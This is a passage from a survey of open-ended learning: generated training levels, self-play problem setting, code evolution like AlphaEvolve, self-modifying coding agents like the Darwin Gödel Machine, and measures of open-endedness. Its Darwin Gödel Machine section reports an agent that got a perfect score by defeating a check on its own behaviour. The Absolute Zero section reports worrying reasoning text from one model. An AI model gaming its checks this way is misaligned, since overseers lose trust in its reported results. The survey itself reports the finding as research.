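The generated levels suggest how this happened. An early level provided ready-made workstations and extra resources so the agent could practise making iron armour. A level derived from it removed this help, and other levels added more enemies. A later level required the agent to descend to the floor where the gnomes live.

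The best baseline was ordinary training with no curriculum. Prioritized Level Replay, Sampling for Learnability and domain randomization could only choose among Craftax's random seeds, which change the terrain but not the rules or the starting equipment. The result is therefore better evidence that a richer space of levels helps than that the language model designs a good curriculum. A program that made random changes through the same code interface would be a useful comparison. The budget of 2 billion steps doesn't include Qwen3's computation.

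Mitsides and colleagues also changed or removed one part of the system at a time, with five runs for each version:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Random choice of parent | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters) | 45.88 |
| Smallest language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| Language model sees neither the parent nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

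When the language model could set only the goal, most of the improvement over ordinary training disappeared, so the changes to the world matter most. Choosing parents at random had little effect on the average return, but success against gnome warriors fell from 14.7 to 0.6 percent, so the average doesn't reflect much of what careful selection contributes. The last version removed both the agent's results and the earlier level, so it doesn't show whether the language model needs the results or just a level to build on.

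The system can't add mechanics that the Craftax engine doesn't support, and a new game would need its own interface. The learnability score still favours levels decided by luck, like the two-corridor level described earlier. Mitsides and colleagues suggest adding a measure of learning progress like OMNI's, which would be zero for such a level.

### Voyager, Eurekaverse and AutoEnv

An earlier system, Voyager (2023), had GPT-4 propose tasks in Minecraft and write programs to carry them out. Voyager saved the working programs in a skill library, so it improved by accumulating code rather than by training a network. Zhang and colleagues point out that this approach depends on commands written for the particular game. OMNI's agents instead learn using the game's basic actions, which can take more computation.

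Eurekaverse uses language models to write terrain for training robots. Mitsides and colleagues say it focuses on movement and physical robustness, whereas they wanted to teach an agent to plan ahead in a long game.

The agents tested in AutoEnv are themselves language models. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, began with 100 themes and had coding agents turn each one into a small text-based world, at an average cost of $4.12. They then applied three checks:

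- An agent plays briefly to see whether the environment crashes or hangs.
- The environment must reliably produce levels whose goals the agent can reach.
- GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 both play it. If the weaker model consistently scores higher, the developers treat the reward as close to random and discard the environment.

Sixty-five environments passed, so if the average cost covers all 100 attempts, each usable environment cost about $6.30. Zhang, Peng and colleagues kept 36 for a benchmark, on which seven language models available in 2025 scored between 12 and 49 percent of the maximum reward. The scores are low partly because the researchers left out environments that were too easy. In eight of the 36, words have misleading meanings; for example, poison restores health.

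The third check could also remove good environments. Enhanced POET treats a changed ranking of agents as a sign of novelty, while AutoEnv treats a reversed ranking as a sign of a fault. Either explanation is possible, so it makes sense to read an environment's code before discarding it.

On the benchmark, a method for improving agents helped less across a wider variety of environments, gaining about 8 points on six of them but only about 3 on all 36. OMNI-EPIC, Dreaming in Code and AutoEnv came mainly from university researchers, so they aren't evidence of how much AI companies rely on generated environments to train their latest models.

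### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model both to set programming problems and to solve them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out whichever one is missing. For example, a program might sort the letters of a word, turning "stone" into "enost":

- **Deduction:** given the program and "stone", predict the output.
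- **Abduction:** given the program and "enost", find an input that produces it. "Notes" also works.
- **Induction:** given inputs and outputs, work out the program.

Python runs each proposed program to find the correct output, rejects programs that fail, and checks the solver's answers. To encourage variety, the prompt includes some of the model's earlier problems and an instruction to propose something different.

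The solver tries each problem several times. The proposer's reward is 1 − p, where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed, or zero if every attempt fails. Rutherford and colleagues' experiments used the same formula for regret, except that theirs also rewarded impossible problems. With eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875 and four earn it 0.5. The proposer's expected reward over eight attempts is highest when the solver's true chance of success is about 26 percent. This reward therefore favors harder problems than the learnability score does, since that score is highest at 50 percent.

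Two models with 7 billion parameters improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics tests, despite training only on programming problems. Models trained on human-written programming problems gained an average of 0.65 points. On mathematics and programming combined, Zhao and colleagues' best result was 1.8 points above earlier models trained on human-written problems. Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

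The method uses no outside problems, but the models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. As with SPIRAL's self-play, some of the gain may come from getting base models to use abilities they already had. The designer in SPADE, the 2026 system mentioned with PAIRED, earns a related reward.

Zhao and colleagues also report that a version based on Llama 3.1 8B occasionally produced worrying text while reasoning, which they call the "uh-oh moment", and they conclude that this kind of training needs more work on safety. The model might have produced similar text without self-play, so these outputs don't show that self-play was the cause. But nothing in the training discourages such reasoning, because no person reviews each problem and Python checks only the code and the answers.

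### Replacing Picbreeder's users with models

All the systems above have a reward or a target. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) tests whether models can discover interesting things without one. The researchers rebuilt Picbreeder, the picture-breeding website, and replaced its users with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input.

In each session, Gemini 2.5 Pro is given 100 published images and either picks one to continue from or starts from scratch. In each of the next 20 generations, it chooses parents from a set of 15 images, and then it publishes one result. Separate copies of the model rate the published images from 1 to 5. Each experiment had 2,000 sessions and was repeated six times.

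They compared the results with the original human archive. Recognizability measures how closely the archive's best-matching image resembles each of 1,824 everyday objects. The other two columns measure how widely the images and their captions are spread. Higher scores are better in all three columns.

| Who chose the images | Recognizability | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
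| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini, with a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Gemini with 1,000 different personality prompts | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Gemini was much better than chance at producing recognizable images, but its archive was hardly more varied than one produced by chance. It often published dozens of slight variations on one image and kept returning to the same few parents. People's images differed more from their ancestors. For example, the published ancestors of one human-made car include a face, an eye and a frog, while a car bred by Gemini descended from a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

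More memory did not reliably help. Gemini published many duplicates when it had only the current images, and adding one earlier step reduced them. With ten earlier steps, it filled archives with near-identical pictures of soda cans from above. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often kept producing mushroom shapes.

With the thousand personality prompts, the variety of captions slightly exceeds the human score in the table, but this score overstates the real variety. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* reports that dense, unreadable patterns made up 10 to 20 percent of these archives. The captions for such patterns can differ widely even when a person would see little worth keeping.

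The experiment doesn't establish the limits of what models can do. The researchers tested randomness, memory and personality prompts separately, and they fixed the length of sessions because the models otherwise published almost at once. They also didn't run a controlled study in which people judged the images. A run with full memory that matches the human archive's size costs about $10,000, which is a practical obstacle. The human figures come from a single archive, so they can't show how much another group of users would have differed.

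### Checking generated tasks

These experiments point to four faults that anyone using generated tasks should check for:

| Fault | How it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs but poses a different task | The agent passes without doing what the description asks | Have people judge a sample of episodes and compare their verdicts with the code's |
| The agent can earn reward without pursuing the goal | Returns rise while the success rate stays low | Measure success with a function that doesn't affect the reward |
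| Variety narrows | The archive fills with near copies, or most entries share a few ancestors | Measure variety and ancestry, and look at a sample |
| The model's preferences replace people's | A different judge produces a very different archive | Have people rate a sample without seeing the model's ratings |

The first fault appears even in published examples. In one of OMNI's experiments, GPT-4 proposed tasks for a simulated kitchen and wrote code to test for success. For "Slice the potato with the knife", the code checks that the agent has seen the potato and the knife and that the potato ends up sliced, but not that the agent used the knife. In another example, GPT-4 translated code into English and turned a condition that the pot contain a knife into an instruction to put a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave.

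Faldor and colleagues measured how often such mismatches occur by asking 50 people to judge whether OMNI-EPIC's agents had succeeded. They agreed with the success function 72.7 percent of the time. If the same rate applied to the 22 tasks attempted in the short run described above, people would dispute about six verdicts. Some of those disagreements may come from vague descriptions rather than faulty code. A wrong verdict also affects later tasks, because the language model uses the archive to decide what to propose next.

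OMNI-EPIC's success function doesn't affect the reward, so the agent has less opportunity to exploit it. But the same language model writes both the reward function and the success function from the same description, so an error in interpreting the task can make both wrong in the same way. Using a different model to write the success function would make this less likely.

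## Applying open-ended search to programs and to the agent's own code

Language models can write solutions as well as tasks. In code evolution, a system stores programs in an archive, has a language model write altered copies of some of them, runs each copy to get a score, and uses the results to choose which programs to alter next. POET and MAP-Elites run a similar loop but make random changes, whereas a language model can read a program and change it for a reason. The method works only when a solution can be written as a program and, as *EvoMaestro* (2026) notes, when an automatic score is reliable enough to judge it.

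### The loop on a packing problem

Suppose the task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles of any size in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A person writes a description of the task, a simple starting program and an evaluator. The evaluator runs a program, checks that its circles lie inside the square and don't overlap, and adds up their radii.

The starting program puts 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and fits one of radius 0.041 into a gap, which gives a score of 2.541. The later scores here are made up:

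| Program | How the language model made it | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starting grid | 2.541 | Stored |
| B | A with every radius 2 percent larger | None | Rejected because circles overlap |
| C | A with staggered rows | 2.48 | Stored because the layout is new |
| D | A plus a routine that adjusts all positions and radii | 2.60 | Stored |
| E | C plus the routine from D | 2.63 | Stored as the new best |

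A system that kept only its best program would have discarded C, so E would have had no staggered layout to start from. The best packings from real systems score about 2.636.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, argue that searching among programs can be better than searching among coordinates because many good mathematical objects have short descriptions in code. The search therefore tends to avoid messy arrangements that no small adjustment can improve. But calling a language model takes far more computation than moving a circle, so the researchers mostly evolve programs that do their own searching. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best solution so far, and a single call can lead to millions of quick attempts.

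### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

The method goes back to FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system published in *Nature* in January 2024. It evolved one short Python function at a time and used millions of samples from a small language model. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which concerns large sets of points with no three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins. AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, evolves files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. Its evaluations can run for hours, while FunSearch's had to finish within about 20 minutes.

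Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and found a better one in several. For one problem it produced a general construction, which another AI system, Deep Think, proved correct. A third system, AlphaProof, then wrote the proof in a form that a computer can check. AlphaEvolve did best when the score rose smoothly as solutions improved. It fell short of known results on some other problems.

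The cost depends heavily on the problem. For one simple inequality, repeated runs with a cheap language model beat the published bound for a few dollars, but the same model could not find the most elaborate constructions for a harder problem. The amount of human time required also varies. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem, whereas *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

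Researchers have since built open-source versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve, another open-source version, to search for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve itself to software that computes on encrypted data. The evaluator compiles each program, and only correct, high-ranking ones return to the database.

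A much simpler system can also work. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that makes one language model call per iteration and keeps a current champion instead of an evolving population. The paper reports that, for $28, the script broke ten records on Packomania, a website that tracks the best known packings.

### How much the search contributes

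*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. The first asks a language model for many independent programs and picks the best. The second shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring those that scored well. With a budget of $20 per problem, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the second did so on six.

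ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain. On the problem of finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593 and both simple methods reached only 438, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. Still, a complicated system needs to beat repeated sampling on the same budget before its results can be attributed to its archive or selection rule.

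Reformulating the problem helped more than changing the search. For one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the comparison also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, and all three reached 0.3482. They call current systems a "confined" form of open-endedness because people set the space of solutions and the search can't change it.

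Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four systems. In the median run, about 30 percent of the added lines of code were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The most common edits adjusted numerical constants, but an edit was more likely to raise the score if it added an external software library, made the program faster or changed its structure.

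On mathematical problems, an ordinary tuning method could often replace the later part of a search run. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from partway through runs and tuned their constants with 24 evaluations each. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score. This is evidence that runs go on too long, although the search still supplied the program's structure.

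High scores can also be misleading when the evaluator tests only a sample of cases. On programming contest problems, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the best programs on private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems scored. It makes sense to keep some test cases out of the search and to tune a promising program before running more iterations.

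### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs but leaves the system that writes them unchanged. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a system as self-evolving only if the changes last and affect how it handles later tasks. The programs in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive are coding agents, which use a language model to read, write and run code. The machine meets the survey's condition because these agents edit their own code.

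Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial, which is impractical for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
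2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks, and more if it does well enough. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

If α is an agent's success rate and n its number of working children, the chance of picking it as a parent is proportional to

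1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here is the calculation for a made-up archive of three agents:

| Agent | Success rate | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 41% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 49% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.024 | 10% |

Agent B is the most likely parent although A scores higher, because the system has not yet tried any changes to B.

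The first agent could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Later agents could view selected lines and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. The language models stayed the same throughout, so all the improvement came from the code around them.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real faults in Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. They also tried versions with parts of the system changed:

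| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification, the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The last row helps explain why the archive is useful. By itself, returning to the best agent after a bad change raised the SWE-bench score by almost 20 points. Allowing weaker agents to be parents added another 10. The best agent descended from two agents that scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56, and a search that always chose the top scorer would not have built on them.

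Zhang and colleagues gave each method the same number of iterations, not the same budget. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, while runs without the archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each. They argue that extra spending would not help a method that has stopped improving. That is plausible for the version without an archive, which barely improved, but a longer run would be a fairer test of the version without self-modification.

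Audits have since found that many SWE-bench Verified problems have faulty tests and that language models had seen some of the problems in training, so the rise to 50 percent is now mainly of historical interest. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, where the starting agent scored 14.2 percent. So part of the apparent gain came from selecting agents that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

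Some improvements carried over to other settings. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. But with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Polyglot agent scored 36.8 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that the improvements generalize across models, but a gain of about one point suggests that the new code mostly made up for weaknesses of the original model. In a separate experiment, they reported that one agent got a perfect score by defeating a check on its behaviour instead of correcting it.

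### Later self-modifying agents

Several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine change how modifications are chosen or made. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, because an agent that programs well does not necessarily produce better agents. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each change on a comparison of several agents and tasks, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine bases it on one agent's attempt at one task. The system in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) makes several separate changes to the same parent, inspects the code and combines the compatible changes, without using task scores to decide which to keep.

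The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the step that proposes improvements. It also uses programming tests to identify agents that will be good at changing their own code, which would make less sense if the task were writing poetry. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes changes into one program, all of which the agent can edit. This system matched the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on Polyglot and did better than earlier self-improving systems at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Its agents added features such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance. The evolved procedure for making changes also helped on a new task, grading mathematical solutions.

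The results in *Hyperagents* don't support the description of systems of this kind as "fully open-ended" in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The tasks, language models and tests were fixed, as was the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. The researchers say they have not yet established unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

### An open route to a fixed goal

People disagree about what counts as open-ended partly because they use the term both for searches with no fixed objective and for searches whose path isn't specified in advance. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that open-ended systems don't optimize a fixed objective, yet they list FunSearch among applications of open-ended methods. Nobody specifies which programs FunSearch will generate along the way, but a person chooses the score it optimizes.

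| System | Who or what supplies the problems | What the search can change |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A person | Programs that solve the problem |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A fixed benchmark | The agent's code |
| *Hyperagents* | Fixed benchmarks | The agent's code and its procedure for making changes |
| Absolute Zero | The language model being trained | The problems and the model's weights |
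| POET | Random changes to earlier courses | The courses and the walkers |

A search with a fixed goal can run out of useful work. For example, no program can improve on the best possible packing of 26 circles. The Darwin Gödel Machine excludes agents with perfect scores from becoming parents, so it would have no agents left to modify if every agent in its archive solved every task. An archive can help a system reach such a limit, but the system needs new problems to go beyond it.

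Systems that generate problems still have some fixed goals, since POET always rewards walking forward and Absolute Zero always rewards correct answers. Their problems can get harder as the learner improves, but nobody picks each problem because its solution would be useful. By contrast, people can check the value of a better packing or a faster program. Someone with one well-defined problem and a reliable evaluator therefore has little reason to generate others, unless they serve as stepping stones toward solving it.

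Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving tasks along with self-modifying agents, but they have not tested this. Two agents' scores would then be comparable only if both had attempted the same tasks. The system would need to re-test old agents on new tasks, as POET does when it transfers walkers, or keep a separate set of tasks that the agents can't change.

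## Measuring whether progress is open-ended

A student's scores are hard to compare over time when its tasks keep changing. If it solved 60 percent of its mazes last week and solves 50 percent this week, it may have become worse, or the teacher may have made the mazes harder.

A useful measure has to separate progress from mere novelty, and a count of new results can't do that. A program that draws 15-by-15 mazes at random will practically never repeat one, because there are so many possible layouts. The number of distinct mazes would rise steadily for as long as the program ran, although the millionth maze would be no more interesting than the first. Evolving populations drift in a similar way, because mutation keeps producing new variants even when none of them is an improvement.

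### Evolutionary activity statistics

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed an early method for artificial life in the 1990s. It relies on the idea that selection preserves useful things, so anything that lasts much longer than chance would allow is probably useful. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), describe the procedure:

1. Decide what to count as a component, such as a gene variant, a whole genotype or a species.
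2. Run the system and record how long each component survives.
3. Make a shadow run, which replaces every outcome of selection with a random choice.
4. Subtract the survival times in the shadow run from those in the real one. The remainder is evolutionary activity.
5. Track the activity of new components, the typical activity per component, and the diversity of components.

If a genotype survives for 500 generations and genotypes in the shadow run survive for about 40, its activity is roughly 460. Researchers then classify the system by how these quantities behave over a long run:

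| Class | Activity of new components | Typical activity per component | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, none | Zero | Zero | Bounded |
| 2, uncreative | Zero | Unbounded | Bounded |
| 3, bounded | Positive | Bounded | Bounded |
| 4a, unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Unbounded |
| 4b, unbounded | Positive | Unbounded | Bounded |
| 4c, unbounded | Positive | Unbounded | Unbounded |

The original method measured typical activity by the mean, which a single unchanging component can distort. Suppose nine components keep getting replaced and have an activity of about 20 each, while a tenth never changes. The tenth gains activity in every generation, so the mean rises forever. Alastair Channon proposed using the median, which stays at about 20 in this example. But the median also rises forever if more than half of the components never change.

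Shadow runs are hard to make in many systems because the researcher has to find every point at which selection acts, and nobody can make one for life on Earth. Researchers studying the fossil record instead assumed that any species common enough to leave fossils had been successful.

Dolson and colleagues point out that it is fairly easy to build a system that reaches the highest class without doing anything people would consider open-ended. The simulated world Geb passed a test of this kind but was far less diverse than nature.

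### The MODES measures

Dolson and colleagues treat open-endedness as a matter of degree. Their MODES toolbox measures change, novelty, complexity and ecology separately, so researchers can see which of these a modification to the system affects.

MODES usually replaces the shadow run with a persistence filter. The researcher marks every component at one point in the run, waits a fixed number of generations, and keeps only those with living descendants. This removes most harmful mutations, because their lineages die out quickly. After a short wait, more components remain through drift alone, so comparisons between systems need waits of similar length relative to population size. Without selection, a well-mixed asexual population of 200 typically takes about 400 generations before all its members descend from one earlier individual, and selection shortens this time considerably.

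When the components are genomes, MODES also removes the parts that do nothing. It disables one site at a time and keeps the site only if disabling it lowers fitness. The four measures then apply to whatever remains:

- **Change** is the number of current components that were absent at the previous measurement.
- **Novelty** is the number of current components that were absent at every previous measurement.
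- **Complexity** is the largest number of useful sites in any one component.
- **Ecology** is the Shannon entropy of the population, −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), where P(c) is the share of the population that component c makes up. It rises when there are more components or when their shares are more equal.

Suppose components A, B and C have 6, 8 and 11 useful sites:

| Measurement | Components after filtering | Change | Novelty | Complexity | Ecology |
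|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A 50%, B 50% | – | – | 8 | 1.00 |
| Second | B 75%, C 25% | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.81 |
| Third | A 50%, B 25%, C 25% | 1 | 0 | 11 | 1.50 |

At the third measurement, A has returned. Change is 1 because A was absent last time, but novelty is 0 because A had appeared before. A system that cycles through the same few designs forever would show this pattern.

An early version of MODES has already helped explain why a system works. Lisa Soros used it on Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures that must find a place matching their colours before they can reproduce. She removed suspected causes of open-endedness one at a time, including the minimal criterion for reproducing, and found strong evidence that change and novelty in Chromaria depended on each of them.

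Measuring the four features separately also avoids assuming that they rise together. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) found that novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely linked in the system it examined. The complexity measure is rough because disabling one site at a time misses sites that can compensate for each other, so a fragile genome can appear more complex than a robust one.

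A more basic limitation is that researchers can only gather statistics on the kinds of things they decided in advance to count, as *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) points out. In Tierra, for example, a count of genotypes would record a parasite as one more short program. Somebody had to read its code to discover that it reproduced by running its neighbour's copying routine.

### ANNECS: challenges created and later solved

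MODES suits populations of evolving organisms. For systems that generate environments, Wang and colleagues introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, along with Enhanced POET. A new environment adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

1. It passes the minimal criterion when the system tests it against every agent from the run so far, including archived ones. It must be neither too easy nor too hard for them.
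2. The system eventually solves it.

The first condition excludes a course that some past agent could already cross easily, so a system can't raise its count by returning to old challenges. The second excludes impossible courses. A random maze generator would therefore add little to its count, even though it can produce endless distinct mazes.

Wang and colleagues plotted the median count over five runs of each system. The two curves were similar at first, but the original POET's later flattened while Enhanced POET's kept rising. The researchers had expected the original system to level off because it had few types of obstacle, so the result is reasonable evidence that ANNECS detects a real limit. But Enhanced POET also had a new novelty measure and transfer rule, so the curves don't show how much of the difference came from the terrain.

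ANNECS counts every qualifying environment equally, so a course with slightly wider gaps than the last one can add as much as a course that requires a new way of walking. The count also depends on the pass mark, so two systems' totals are comparable only if their pass marks are equivalent.

### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a particular observer if it produces a sequence of artifacts that are both novel and learnable to that observer. An artifact might be a maze, a trained agent or a scientific paper.

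The observer has a model that predicts later artifacts from the ones it has seen. Let ℓ(t, T) be the loss, or prediction error, on artifact T after the observer has seen the first t artifacts. E stands for the average over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

An observer who stopped learning at any point would therefore always find a harder artifact to predict further ahead. The system is learnable if, for every T and every t < t′ < T,

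E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that seeing more of the history always improves predictions of later artifacts. This property applies to the whole sequence, unlike the learnability score p(1 − p), which applies to a single level.

The made-up losses below satisfy both conditions:

| Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 2 | Loss on artifact 3 | Loss on artifact 4 | Loss on artifact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
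| 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | – | – | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 7 |

The losses rise from left to right along each row, so later artifacts are harder to predict for an observer with a fixed amount of experience. The losses decrease from top to bottom in each column, so an observer with more experience predicts the same artifact better.

A television that shows only random noise fails the novelty condition. The observer's expected loss might fall from 5 to 3 as it learns how often each shade appears. But all frames come from the same distribution, so at any given moment the expected loss is the same for every future frame, and each row of the table would have the same value throughout.

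If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, the next channel can be a surprise, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict it. The expected loss on the fifth channel might be 9 whether the observer has watched one channel or four, so the columns would be flat and the system would fail the learnability condition.

### Finite open-endedness: AdA, POET and AlphaGo

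Both conditions refer to an endless sequence, but every real run ends, so Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets them up to some time horizon. For AdA, DeepMind's agent for XLand tasks, they put the horizon at about one month of training. Until then, a person trying to predict what the agent can do would keep seeing new abilities, and the order in which the tasks appear would help the person understand them. Novelty then starts to level off because the task space and the agent's network are too limited. The month is a rough estimate, since Hughes and colleagues infer it from published training results and do not measure any observer's prediction losses.

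Like Wang and colleagues, they expect POET to run out of new challenges eventually. Until then, its random mutations keep producing unexpected courses, but each mutation is small enough that an observer can predict much about a course from its ancestors.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is their example of a system that is open-ended but narrow. Its artifacts are the successive policies it produced during training. These were novel to expert players because they won with moves that professionals would rarely make. They were also learnable, since people who studied AlphaGo's play could improve their results against it. But the policies only play Go, so no amount of this training would lead to a discovery in chemistry. AlphaGo also can't keep improving forever, because Go has a finite number of positions.

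Hughes and colleagues apply the same reasoning to foundation models trained on a fixed dataset. An observer who can model that dataset will eventually find nothing new in the output, as with the noisy television. They accept that a person might not notice for a long time, because human memory is small compared with the breadth of the data. This reasoning doesn't directly apply to a model like Absolute Zero, which generates its own training problems.

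### Testing the definition

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it. Someone who already knew the perfect Go strategy, and judged each policy by its results against that strategy, would find nothing new in AlphaGo's successors. An average player would eventually stop learning from them, because the moves would become too strange to imitate. Hughes and colleagues reply that the judgment is objective once somebody has chosen the observer, and that people are the natural choice when the aim is to produce something people value. They also require the observer to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the artifacts and invent more interesting ones.

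Even when the observer is fixed, a claim of open-endedness is only as convincing as the observer's method of prediction. Suppose a program counts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the observer always predicts that the latest number it has seen will appear again. If the loss is the distance from the true number, then after seeing t numbers, the observer's loss on a later number T is T − t. This increases with T and decreases with t, so both conditions hold forever and counting is open-ended for this observer. An observer that has learned to add one predicts every number perfectly, so the sequence has no novelty for it.

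The learnability condition is also very strict. It must hold for every artifact and every pair of earlier moments, so a sequence of 1,000 artifacts requires about 166 million comparisons. A single artifact that teaches the observer nothing would break it, because the loss would not fall. Forgetting also breaks it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone who reads increasingly hard Wikipedia articles, forgets what a derivative is, and then finds the article on the chain rule harder than before.

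They suggest a weaker version, in which more history only rarely fails to help:

P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ

Here δ is a small probability, and they leave open whether it should be constant. This version is much more practical, but whoever applies it has to choose δ, and a lenient choice would let weaker systems pass.

The novelty condition has the opposite weakness. It requires later artifacts to be harder to predict but sets no minimum increase, so increases that shrink towards zero would satisfy it. It also can't be checked completely on a finite record, because the last artifact has no successor to compare it with.

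A researcher could save the artifacts from a run, train a predictor on the first 100, 200, 300 and so on, and fill in a table like the one above. Clear trends along the rows and down the columns would be useful evidence even if some entries broke the pattern. Hughes and colleagues suggest that people or language models could judge novelty and learnability instead.

### Sigaud's simpler definition

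Sigaud and colleagues require much less. In their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, however long it has already run, it will later produce something new to that observer. Novelty can be occasional, but it must never stop, so the process has to produce infinitely many distinct things.

This definition is easier to apply, and it separates open-endedness from other properties, such as remembering old skills. However, it admits trivial cases. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that a naive observer would consider an agent open-ended if its goals were to count to ever larger numbers. The same is true of an agent that aims for ever higher speeds, even if they approach a limit it can never pass. They propose using a more demanding observer or requiring new kinds of goals. They say the definition's main limitation is that it doesn't require the agent to improve.

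One proposed test is to plot the number of new goals over time. If the curve levels off at a constant, the system is not open-ended, whereas logarithmic or faster growth suggests that it is. The difference can be hard to see because logarithmic growth keeps slowing. A logarithmic curve that gains 100 goals between iterations 1,000 and 10,000 gains only 30 more by iteration 20,000 and doesn't complete the next 100 until iteration 100,000. Dolson and colleagues therefore recommend fitting mathematical models to the data instead of judging a plateau by eye. Even then, a good fit to an unbounded curve only suggests that growth will continue, since it is based on the run so far.

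### Whether to measure open-endedness at all

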